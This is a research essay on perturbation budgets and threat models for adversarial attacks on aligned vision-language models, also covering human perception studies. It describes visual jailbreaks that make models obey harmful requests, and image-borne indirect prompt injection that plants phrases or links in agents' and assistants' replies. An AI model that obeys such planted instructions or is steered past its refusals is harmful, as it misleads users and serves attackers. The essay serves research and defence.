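# Perceptibility budgets and realistic threat models for adversarial attacks on aligned models

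## What a perturbation budget is and where the usual numbers come from

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a machine-learning model fail. Researchers usually make one by slightly changing an ordinary input, such as a photograph or a recording. This change is called the perturbation, and the perturbation budget is the largest perturbation the attack may use, on some stated measure. The budget is usually meant to keep a person from noticing the change. That reason applies only if someone sees or hears the input before the model acts on it, and in many attacks on current AI systems it is not obvious who that would be.

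Many of these attacks target aligned models, which developers have trained to follow their rules, for example to refuse harmful requests. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether such a model stays "helpful and harmless" when given the worst input an attacker can construct. An aligned model under attack can write what its developer forbade or pass on a message that the attacker planted, whereas the image classifiers that earlier research concentrated on can only mislabel a picture.

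An adversarial example does not have to involve a small change. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term, recalls in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that it first meant a clean image with a tiny perturbation, and he prefers a later definition that drops this condition. One of his examples is an unaltered photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". He counts it as adversarial because he was looking for a strange context that would fool the model.

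Whether an attack has to be subtle therefore depends on the threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and of what the defender does. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes the attacker in terms of knowledge, goals and capabilities. An attacker with full access to the target model can mount a white-box attack. An attacker without it can mount a transfer attack, building the input on other models in the hope that it also works on the target. The budget belongs under capabilities, where Zhao and colleagues say the most common constraint is a limit on the distance between the clean and altered images. Carlini and colleagues also distinguish between a malicious user, who types or uploads the input himself and has nobody to hide it from, and a malicious third party, whose content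 reaches the model through someone else and who may need to hide it from that person.

### Measuring a change to an image

A digital image is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 255, one for each colour of each pixel. At 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, a common input size for vision models, the list has 150,528 entries. Researchers usually rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1, so that the smallest possible step is 1/255. Write δᵢ for the change to entry i and n for the number of entries. The two usual measures of the whole perturbation are

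L∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

Both are p-norms, which raise the size of each change to the power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. L∞ is the limit as p grows. ε is the largest norm allowed, so "ε = 8/255 in L∞" means that the attacker may alter every entry of the image by up to 8 steps out of 255.

A third measure starts from the mean squared error, MSE = (δ₁² + … + δₙ²)/n, and expresses it in decibels as the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

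PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE)

The 1 is the highest possible pixel value; on the original scale it would be 255². A higher PSNR means a smaller change.

An L∞ limit of ε also bounds the L2 norm and the PSNR. In the worst case, an attacker changes all n entries by exactly ε, which gives an L2 norm of ε√n and a mean squared error of ε². *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) gives the L2 conversion. For the 224 by 224 image, √n is about 388, so at ε = 8/255 the L2 norm is at most 388 × 8/255, or about 12.2, and the PSNR is at least 20 · log₁₀(255/8), or about 30 dB. Doubling ε doubles the L2 bound and lowers the PSNR bound by about 6 dB.

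| L∞ limit | Share of the pixel range | Largest L2 change (224×224×3) | Lowest PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 6.1 | 36 dB |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 12.2 | 30 dB |
| 16/255 | 6.3% | 24.3 | 24 dB |
| 32/255 | 12.5% | 48.7 | 18 dB |
| 128/255 | 50% | 194.8 | 6 dB |

The conversion works only from L∞ to L2. An attacker with an L2 budget of 12.2 and no L∞ limit could turn 49 pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged, which would look very different from a faint grain over the whole image. L2 figures also depend on image size. On a 32 by 32 pixel image, ε = 8/255 allows an L2 change of only about 1.7, although the PSNR floor is still 30 dB.

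Real attacks often change an image less than the limit allows. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared several attacks on vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. With ε at 16/255, an earlier method called M-Attack averaged a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.59 dB, equivalent to a typical change of 9.5 steps rather than 16. No image within 16/255 of its original can score below 24 dB. Another method, X-Transfer, is listed at 12.73 dB, so its images must have gone over the limit or differed from their originals in some other way. Kwak and colleagues also report two scores meant to be closer to human vision. SSIM compares local structure, and LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images.

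A budget of a few steps per pixel can be enough for an attacker because small changes to many inputs add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a linear model, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with the number of inputs, while the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε. Goodfellow et al. argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

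### Sound and text

For recordings the customary measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the original sound divided by the power of the added noise, in decibels. With xᵢ for the samples of the original and δᵢ for the changes to them,

SNR = 10 · log₁₀((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/(δ₁² + … + δₙ²))

At an SNR of 20 dB, the signal has 100 times the power of the noise, so the noise has 1% of the signal's power. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the noise has 10% of the signal's amplitude. At 40 dB, the noise has 0.01% of the signal's power and 1% of its amplitude. Unlike PSNR, which compares the change with the highest value the format allows, SNR compares it with the sound in the recording. The same hiss therefore gives a lower SNR on a quiet recording than on a loud one. SNR is also averaged over the whole clip, so the same amount of hiss gives the same SNR whether it falls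 under speech or in a pause.

An attacker can replace a word but can't change it by 3%, so text has no equivalent of a faint hiss in a recording. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how much this restricts the attacker. In MiniGPT-4, one of the vision-language models attacked in the paper, an image takes up 32 tokens, the word-like units a language model processes. There are about 10^362,507 possible images of 224 by 224 pixels, but only about 10^128 sequences of 32 words from a vocabulary of ten thousand. Even an attacker who has to stay within 8/255 of a given photograph, and so has at most 17 choices for each color value, can choose from roughly 10^185,000 images.

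Some text budgets limit how many tokens an attacker may add or how many edits the attacker may make. Others cap perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Carlini and colleagues let the attacker alter up to 30 tokens. Qi and colleagues allowed 32, to match the space taken up by the image, and deliberately set no limit on how odd the text could look. Token limits like these restrict how much an attacker can change, but they don't ensure that the change goes unnoticed. Any reader would notice 30 tokens of gibberish at the end of a polite question, though both limits allow them.

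### How 8/255 became customary

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the first rationale for the L∞ limit, basing it on the precision of image encoding, not human vision. An image with 8 bits per value discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not treat two images differently if every difference between them is smaller than that. Their well-known demonstration on a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, used ε = 0.007, which they matched to the smallest bit of the 8-bit encoding. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used 0.25, a quarter of the whole range, because each pixel there is essentially ink or no ink and people can still read the digit. The precision argument does not justify a limit of 8/255 or 16/255.

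The number 8 became standard through the work of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They trained classifiers on adversarial examples to make them resistant, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8 out of 255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images and 45.8% under their strongest white-box attack. They wrote that the set of allowed perturbations should capture "perceptual similarity between images", but adopted the L∞ limit, which was already under study, and left fuller notions of similarity to future research. The main text gives no reason for choosing 8.

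They did, however, publish the networks and invite others to attack them. That probably did more to make the number standard than an argument would have, since nobody can compare two defences fairly unless both faced the same ε. Within a year, *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) treated 8/255 as part of what the defence claimed. *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* (2023), which tests mainly at 8/255, calls both that figure and 16/255 "widely adopted perturbation budgets".

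### How 16/255 reached vision-language models

The larger figure appears to go back to Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They attacked an ImageNet classifier on all 50,000 validation images with ε from 2 to 128, and found that the simplest method made images unrecognisable even to people at the top of that range. For the rest of the paper, including their test of whether adversarial images survive printing and photographing, they kept ε at or below 16 because such perturbations are "only perceived as a small noise ..." and the attacks still produce plenty of errors within that limit. They cite no experiment with viewers for the first reason, and the second concerns only how well the attack works.

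The same three researchers drew ε from between 0 and 16 when they trained ImageNet models to resist attack, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). Google Brain then made the range a rule in a competition at the 2017 NIPS conference, which drew 91 entries for untargeted attacks, 65 for targeted ones and 107 defences. The organisers, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) that the software picked ε at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255 for each batch of images. *CAAD 2018* (2018) describes a similar competition with a limit between 4 and 16, set to ensure that the distortions were "visually imperceptible".

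After the contest, researchers tended to drop the lower values of ε and keep the maximum. Dong and colleagues, who won both attack tracks, set ε to 16 in nearly all their published experiments. Their results suggest why a transfer attacker would want the maximum, since success against a model they had not seen rose roughly linearly with ε. When they had full access to the model, their repeated small steps soon fooled it on every image as ε grew, so a larger budget gained nothing. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) justifies 16/255 only as the "competition distortion bound", and doubles it for targeted attacks. However, *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) notes that 16/255 "has become the norm" on ImageNet and argues that it is too large to leave a viewer's perception unchanged.

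Researchers kept using 16/255 when they began attacking aligned models that accept images. Qi and colleagues altered a picture of a panda within that limit so that several models would obey harmful instructions they normally refuse. They also ran the attack with no limit, starting from random noise. In their threat model, the attacker supplies both the picture and the harmful request, and nobody else is there to inspect the picture, so it is hard to say what the limit was meant to prevent. *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also uses 16/255 for such attacks, with 128/255 as a harsher test. Kwak and colleagues used the same budget and took their source images from the 2017 competition, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels.

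Some papers still use the smaller budgets. *Chain of Attack* (2024) recommends an ε of about 8 to balance success and image quality, and *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests at 4/255 and 8/255. Because budgets vary across this literature, readers need to check them before comparing success rates.

### What the numbers are supposed to guarantee

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers to see how researchers justified their choice of measure. Pixel p-norms were used in 27 of them, each with more than a hundred citations. Of these 27, 20% assumed without evidence that the norm matches human perception, 50% used it because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. The survey is small and predates attacks on aligned models, so it doesn't show how researchers justify their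 choices now. But it covers the influential papers from which current practice took its numbers, and by its count none of them had tested whether the norm matches human perception.

In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow calls the norm limit a toy game that spares researchers from paying people to label every altered image, because the original label still applies if the change is small enough. On that view, ε should be as large as possible while the picture still shows the same thing, and he lists the wish for imperceptible changes as a common misconception. He prefers L∞ to L2 for the same reason. In his MNIST comparison, the closest 4 and 9 are only 2.83 apart in L2, while a 4 with uniform noise is 4.8 from its original, though it is still plainly a 4. In L∞, the noise measures 0.3 and any change of digit measures at least 0.76, so the change of digit is correctly the larger one. He adds that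 these games are tools for basic research and do not model real security problems.

Recent work on vision-language models uses the same limit for that purpose. Kwak and colleagues call imperceptibility "central to this threat model". *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) describes a scenario in which an honest user uploads a picture and asks a harmless question, while an attacker who controls only the pixels tries to get a chosen phrase into the answer. The paper calls this attack "realistic rather than merely possible" because the user does not collaborate and the perturbation stays within 16/255, with a PSNR of about 25.2 dB. This scenario does include someone who might look at the picture, but the PSNR figure is little help in judging whether they would notice a change, because a limit of 16/255 already guarantees at least 24 dB. A PSNR of 25.2 dB means that the attack used nearly all of its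 budget, with a typical change of about 14 steps out of the permitted 16.

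## When an attacker needs to stay unnoticed

The honest user in Liu and Lao's scenario sees only the altered picture, and would usually need the original to notice a faint change. The attacker has no reason to supply it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked whether real attackers ever face someone who can make that comparison. They were criticising research on defences against small perturbations, much of which was presented as security work. Goodfellow, who had helped introduce the L∞ limit, was a co-author.

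### Five limits on what an attacker may submit

Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks into five "action spaces" by whether the attacker can choose the starting input and by what the finished input has to look like to a person.

| Action space | Starting input | Condition on the finished input | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given to the attacker | A person can't tell it from the original | None found |
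| Content-preserving perturbation | Given to the attacker | It still shows the same thing, however obvious the change | Pirated stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | A person would take it for a genuine input | Sound that operates a voice assistant while someone listens |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It carries a particular content or payload | Spam that still has to advertise something |
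| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Someone who streams a pirated boxing match has to get past software that compares the video with the copyrighted broadcast. The viewers also want the stream to stay up, and they will put up with odd cropping, a large border or a camera pointed at a television as long as they can follow the fight. The streamer therefore has little need to hide these changes from them.

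The voice assistant case needs more assumptions. An attacker plays something that seems innocuous, such as a voicemail or a television advertisement, to make the device unlock a door or buy something. Gilmer and colleagues note that stealth matters here only if somebody is in the room and the device does not confirm the command aloud. An attacker who doesn't mind the device announcing a purchase has little reason to disguise the command. If either assumption fails, the case moves to the bottom row of the table.

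"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no "compelling example that required indistinguishability" between the altered input and the original. It accepts that a fainter change often helps, because the attacker can deny it more easily or use it for longer before anyone discovers it. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can make a visible one or start from a different input. The paper also reviews the examples other researchers had used as motivation. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and a driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can buy a spray meant to overexpose photographs of the number plate. The paper leaves open the possibility that a realistic case will turn up later.

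*AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) argues that ad-blocking is already a case where an attacker needs to stay unnoticed. Some ad-blockers use a vision model to recognise advertisements on the rendered web page. An advertising network that wants to evade such a blocker can download and study it, but cannot keep drawing new advertisements until one gets past it, and does not want users to notice any change. The paper's perturbations misled seven ad detectors with success rates of 100%. This case fits better than the stop sign because the starting input is fixed and a person is looking at the result. However, that person has never seen the original advertisement, so the altered one only has to keep its message and not look odd, which is a looser condition than being indistinguishable from the original. The advertiser knows the original and may well be stricter about changes than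 the user.

### Four situations with aligned models

Gilmer and colleagues wrote about classifiers, but their scheme also applies to aligned models once it is clear who perceives the input and what that person could compare it with.

The first case is a user trying to jailbreak a chatbot, that is, to make it break its developer's rules. This is the malicious user that Carlini and colleagues describe. He is the only person who sees the input before the model answers, and he already knows how he changed it, so his changes don't need to be imperceptible. He still has to ask for what he wants, so the input is content-constrained at most, though the developer's automated filters may restrict him further.

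An ε has no meaning when the image is not an altered version of another image, as in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026). There, the user attaches either a blank canvas or an ordinary photograph to a written request. The image has not been optimised and does not contain the request. The study covers 17 openly available vision-language models. It counts harmful requests that a model refuses as text alone but answers with the image attached, and harmless requests that a model answers as text alone but refuses with the image attached.

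In the second situation, an honest user uploads a stranger's image. The attacker is a malicious third party, and Carlini and colleagues say only that "there might be stricter constraints on a valid attack" in this case. The user sees the picture, perhaps for a second or two, and compares it with a general idea of what such photographs or screenshots look like. The attack therefore has to be non-suspicious, but the attacker can choose a picture that already looks grainy or badly compressed.

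Recent papers tend to impose the stricter condition anyway. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) requires the altered image to stay "visually identical to the source" while a model describes something else, and gives spreading disinformation as one motive. But a reader who sees the picture next to a false description can spot the mismatch however small the perturbation is, and a reader who gets only the description has no picture to inspect. The strict condition makes more sense when the user knows or has the original, for instance because the picture is famous or a website has returned an altered copy of the user's own photograph, though the user would still have to think of comparing the two.

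The model's answer may also reveal the attack. One danger Liu and Lao describe is a web address in the assistant's reply, which the user can click and may trust because it appears in a familiar interface. For this to work, both the picture and the reply must look normal, but a pixel budget limits only changes to the picture.

In the third situation, an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) reads web pages or files that nobody is watching. An attacker can plant instructions in that material, which is called indirect prompt injection. No person sees the input before the agent acts on it, so nobody compares it with anything. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, makes the general point that a system processing millions of faces cannot have a person check each one, since the job was automated to do without that person. An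 attacker can also wait until no one is looking.

In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) set out a threat model for this case. The user gives the agent a specific, legitimate task, and the attacker controls only an image from outside. The image would "ideally" be plausible in the surrounding workflow, but it does not have to match an original, and their own attack changes the image visibly.

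That mild condition seems about right. The person who set the task may read a log afterwards, and on a public page the site's owner or other visitors may see the image and have it removed. An attacker therefore benefits from being inconspicuous, much as Gilmer and colleagues allowed, but these people can't stop an action the agent has already taken. Liu and Lao, who keep to a limit of 16/255, include agents that read screenshots of live pages among their motivating cases, and there the limit only helps the attacker avoid being noticed by bystanders.

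The fourth situation is a voice assistant in an occupied room, where everyone hears the input before or while the device acts. They compare it with what they expect to hear there, and they have no clean version in mind unless the attacker has altered a song they know well. The sound must be non-suspicious, but it can be quite loud as long as people take it for something harmless.

Gilmer and colleagues contrast two earlier attacks of this kind. One garbled a command so that devices recognized it but people could not understand it. The other slightly changed a clean recording, and the result was 99% similar to the original. Gilmer and colleagues say it depends on the surroundings whether a listener would be less suspicious of a near-perfect copy or a short burst of unintelligible noise. A limit on the signal-to-noise ratio fits only the near-perfect copy, because the garbled command has no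 original signal to compare the noise with.

### Why a small norm does not mean "looks the same"

Suppose somebody does have the original image and compares it carefully with the altered one. A norm limit would then have to separate the changes this person notices from those they miss. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, split this requirement into two conditions. A limit is necessary for similarity if every image that looks the same as the original falls within it, and sufficient if every image within it looks the same as the original. They argue that norm limits meet neither condition.

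An image can exceed the limit and still look much like the original if it is only slightly rotated or shifted. Sharif and colleagues measured two such 32 by 32 pixel photographs, one of a dog and one of a horse. Each still resembled its original, but the L∞ distance was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1, and the L2 distance was at least 15.83. At the customary ε of 8/255, the corresponding limits are 0.03 and about 1.7. The distances are large because moving an edge by a single pixel can replace a dark value with a light one. An ε large enough to allow these images would also allow almost any other picture.

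To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked them to name the digit or object in small images. One group saw clean images, a second saw images altered to fool only a model, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount to mislead people as well.

| Change to the image | Correct on clean images | Correct when altered to fool a model | Correct when altered to mislead people too |
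|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4% to 5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Colour photographs, L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Colour photographs, L∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last two columns show that the norm does not determine how recognisable an altered digit is. At similar distances, people nearly always recognised one set of digits and almost never the other. The experiment is weaker evidence against the usual budgets than it looks, though. An L∞ distance of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the customary limit for these photographs, and the researchers concede that smaller limits might make it impossible to mislead people. They also asked people what the images showed, which does not test whether people noticed the noise.

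Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, analysed how this affects defences. The familiar adversarial example exploits excessive sensitivity, making the model change its answer although the picture still shows the same thing. In an invariance attack, the attacker changes what the picture shows, within the budget, and the model keeps its original answer.

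One of the researchers manually edited 50 images of handwritten digits, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 of the full range. For 88% of the images, at least 70% of the people asked agreed on a new digit. A model with a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy on the standard test images under any perturbation of up to 0.4 agreed with people on only 12% of the edited images. The proof was correct, but its definition of accuracy treats the original label as the right answer even where people now read a different digit.

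This is consistent with Goodfellow's measurement that real digits of different kinds are at least 0.76 apart in L∞, because he compared images in the data set and these edited digits were not in it. Training a model to resist perturbations also made the problem worse. Among automatically generated images that changed people's answers within a limit of 0.3, an undefended model agreed with people on 33%, while a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist perturbations of that size agreed on none.

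For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues show that an L2 change of 19 can replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. They also cite a pattern within 16/255 in L∞ that makes a picture of a cat resemble a shower curtain print. None of these studies changed what a photograph shows with a perturbation limited to 8/255. The evidence that staying within a norm limit is not sufficient is strong for digits and for large limits, but much weaker for the smaller limits now in use.

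Other measures have similar problems. Sharif and colleagues found that the structural score SSIM, which is 1 for identical images, was 0.36 for the slightly rotated horse but 0.89 for two pictures of different animals. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) limits the attacker by LPIPS, the neural-network score, on the grounds that nobody can efficiently compute the true perceptual distance. But *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible perturbations often change which of two images such a metric rates as closer to a third. Sen and colleagues concluded that p-norms, SSIM and neural-network features are all unsafe ways to define a small change.

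Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfect measure of whether two images show the same thing is, in general, as hard as solving the whole recognition task. Such a measure would always place images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, so anyone who had it could classify a new image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. A measure that only predicted which changes people notice might be easier to build.

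### The case for norm budgets

Many researchers who use norm budgets know that these budgets have faults. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the norm-limited threat model "highly limited" in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, but still recommend working on it.

One reason is precision. A claim that a defence withstands "subtle" changes is hard to refute, whereas a claim about every change of up to 8/255 is false as soon as someone finds a counterexample. With f for the model, L for the size of its error and D for the chosen distance, the guide defines robustness as the average, over ordinary inputs x with correct answers y, of

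max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε

Two defences can be ranked on this quantity, but researchers usually can't compute the maximum, so they substitute the worst input their attack finds. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that such a score is relevant only to the extent that the attack would find failures if they existed. By Gilmer and colleagues' count, three papers had shown 18 proposed defences to be weaker than reported. The published numbers were therefore poor guides to safety, but other people could prove them wrong because they were precise.

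The second argument is that if a realistic attacker can submit every input inside a small ball and many others besides, a failure inside the ball is a failure against him too. The 2019 guide says that this is "almost certainly the case". The logic is sound as long as this attacker and one confined to the ball differ only in how far they may change the input, but they often differ in other ways. A researcher with full access to a model can set each pixel exactly, while a stranger who posts a picture online may not know which model will read it, or whether the website will shrink and compress it first.

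Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that academic threat models often assume more access than attackers get. For instance, attacks that work by querying a model tend to need an impractical number of queries. All six attack types they examined were still relevant in practice. They did not survey people who work only with services like ChatGPT, so the results apply more to companies' own models than to public chatbots, which anyone can query. A failure inside a small ball therefore shows that a real attacker would not need a large change, but not whether the attacker would have the necessary access.

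A model's resistance to perturbations inside the ball is weak evidence that it will resist other changes. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models hardened against L∞ perturbations still fail on small rotations and shifts. Gilmer and colleagues tested the handwritten-digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which other researchers had repeatedly failed to break within its L∞ limit of 0.3. When they changed only background pixels, leaving every digit legible, its accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at random also caused a misclassification, after a median of six tries.

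They add that hardening a model has a drawback if it makes the model worse on ordinary images, because an attacker can submit unaltered pictures until the model misclassifies one. Goodfellow disagreed in the paper, arguing that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them.

The third defence doesn't depend on there being an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, whereas a deliberate search for bad inputs might find one. The 2019 guide gives this as a reason to study adversarial examples even when nobody has a motive to attack. Carlini and colleagues took the same view of aligned models in 2023, writing that they were mostly "not concerned with any particular practical adversary" and wanted to find any valid input that made the model misbehave.

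That justifies searching for the worst input, but not keeping the search close to an ordinary picture. Goodfellow's lecture gave a good reason to stay close when attacking classifiers, which is that a nearby picture keeps its original label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that this reason doesn't apply to jailbreaks. A model should never produce certain harmful outputs, whatever input it receives, so researchers can recognize a failure without comparing the input to a nearby original. The label argument still holds when the right answer depends on the picture, as when an honest user asks what a photograph shows.

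Rando and colleagues argue that without a limit, researchers struggle to compare attacks or to tell whether defences are improving, so they don't regard its loss as progress. They would like to see more problems that are narrow and formally defined. They also present the opposing view that researchers could easily have invented toy limits for language models, such as a fixed-length prefix, but chose to study real attackers instead. They ask that each paper state whether it is examining a real vulnerability or trying to advance scientific understanding, so that readers can judge it accordingly.

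## Experiments on whether people can see image perturbations

Three groups of researchers have asked people to look for perturbations at the usual limit of 8/255. Their participants noticed 27%, 39% and more than 80% of them. The results differ partly because the experiments measured different abilities. In a comparison task, people see two images and decide whether they differ. In a detection task, they see one image and decide whether someone has altered it. In a recognition task, they name what the image shows, even if it looks odd. Comparison experiments are the right test of whether an altered image is indistinguishable from its source, but they are a poor measure of what an honest user would notice when opening a stranger's picture, because that user has no original to compare it with.

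### Spotting an altered picture on its own

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people through the online panel Prolific and asked them to pick out altered photographs of birds. The photographs measured 224 by 224 pixels and covered 200 species, and the perturbations came from attacks on two ordinary image classifiers. Before starting, each participant saw a clean photograph beside one altered at 8/255, then a second pair with one altered at only 1/255, to warn them that some cases would be hard. Each participant then judged 50 images, consisting of ten bird photographs in five versions each (clean, and altered at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255).

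People almost always missed the changes at 1/255. They flagged most of the images at 4/255 and over 80% of those at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka concluded that images at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks, and that resistance to smaller perturbations matters more.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from Zhao and colleagues (2023), reported much lower figures in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, alters a picture so that commercial vision-language models describe a different one. They showed participants 50 images in random order, 25 altered and 25 clean, and asked them to label each one "perturbed" or "clean". Averaged over ten groups, participants flagged 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. The researchers stress that participants missed 58% of the altered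 images at the larger limit even though they were looking for perturbations.

Each team's interpretation of its results suits its own proposal. Redgrave and Czajka propose a training method that helps most against small perturbations, while Zhao and colleagues propose an attack that they want to be hard to see. This is no reason to distrust their numbers, but both teams emphasise the share of altered images that people flagged, which is hard to interpret by itself.

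### Hits, false alarms and d′

The share of altered images that people call altered is the hit rate. It depends on how well they see the change and also on how ready they are to answer "altered". Someone who gives that answer every time has a hit rate of 100% and has detected nothing. The false-alarm rate, the share of clean images that people wrongly call altered, exposes this. Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

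d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2%) is about −2.05. The formula assumes that every image gives the viewer some impression of tampering, and that the strength of this impression varies from image to image along a bell curve. Altering the images shifts the whole curve up by d′ standard deviations. The viewer answers "altered" whenever the impression exceeds their own threshold. A more suspicious viewer has a lower threshold, which raises both hits and false alarms but doesn't change d′.

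A d′ of 0 means the viewer is guessing. With equal numbers of clean and altered images, a viewer who leans towards neither answer gets 69% right at a d′ of 1 and 84% right at a d′ of 2.

In the M-Attack-V2 study, participants correctly judged 98% of the clean images in the 16/255 condition and 93.1% in the 8/255 condition, so their false-alarm rates were 2% and 6.9%. We can calculate d′ from these rates and the corresponding hit rates.

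| Limit | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Hit rate for the same d′ with no leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 | 67% |
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 | 82% |

These participants were cautious about flagging images, and at 16/255 they wrongly flagged only 2% of the clean ones. People who could tell the images apart equally well but had no bias toward either answer would have caught 82% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 18% of the clean ones. The perturbation at 16/255 was therefore fairly visible, and participants left many altered images unflagged because they wanted to be sure first.

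Such caution is realistic, because nearly every picture outside an experiment is clean and a moderator who rejected 18% of clean pictures would be useless. The hit rate at a low false-alarm rate is a reasonable guide to how a real moderator would perform, while d′ indicates how visible the perturbations were. Reporting the d′ at 16/255 to two decimals overstates its precision. With 25 clean images, a false-alarm rate of 2% is an average of half an image per person, and a rate of 4%, or one image per person, would lower d′ to 1.55.

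Redgrave and Czajka plot the share of clean images that people called altered but do not print the number, so d′ can't be calculated exactly, though their other results limit its range. Participants almost always missed changes of 1/255, and they are very unlikely to have flagged clean photographs more often than images with those changes. If they flagged fewer than 20% of the clean photographs, d′ at 8/255 was about 1.7 or higher. For d′ to be as low as the 0.88 in the M-Attack-V2 study, they would have had to flag 48% of them. A difference in how readily participants called images altered therefore can't explain the whole gap between the studies, and the people looking at birds do seem to have seen the changes better.

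### Why the two studies disagree

Redgrave and Czajka showed their participants what to look for, using an example at the highest perturbation level in the test. Zhao and colleagues describe no such examples. Someone who has never seen adversarial noise may look for a pasted object or a strange shadow and miss a faint grain. The examples also weaken Redgrave and Czajka's conclusion that the cause of a model's failure at 8/255 is usually identifiable "even by untrained human operators", because their participants had received a little training just before the test.

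Repetition may also have helped participants detect the alterations. Each bird appeared five times, once clean and four times altered, so an attentive participant could compare an image with a version they remembered. Zhao and colleagues do not say whether their clean and altered images showed the same scenes.

The proportion of altered images also differed, at 80% for the birds and 50% for M-Attack-V2. This can greatly change the hit rate even if viewers see equally well. When 80% of the images are altered, a viewer with a d′ of only 0.88 would maximize correct answers by flagging 98% of the altered images and 87% of the clean ones. But people who answered this way would also have flagged most images at 1/255, and Redgrave and Czajka's participants did not.

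Image content probably mattered, though neither team reports results by type of image. Bird photographs often have a plain sky or a blurred background, where noise stands out, whereas busy textures tend to hide it. Zhao and colleagues took their images from the varied set made for the 2017 competition. They do not report the size at which participants saw the images, and shrinking or smoothing an image on the screen can remove fine noise.

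The attacks also differed. With a limit of 8/255, M-Attack-V2 typically changed values by about 6.4 steps. An attack that moved every value by the full 8 steps would add noise about 2 dB stronger. Redgrave and Czajka do not report the average size of their perturbations, so it is unclear how much of the gap a difference in noise strength explains.

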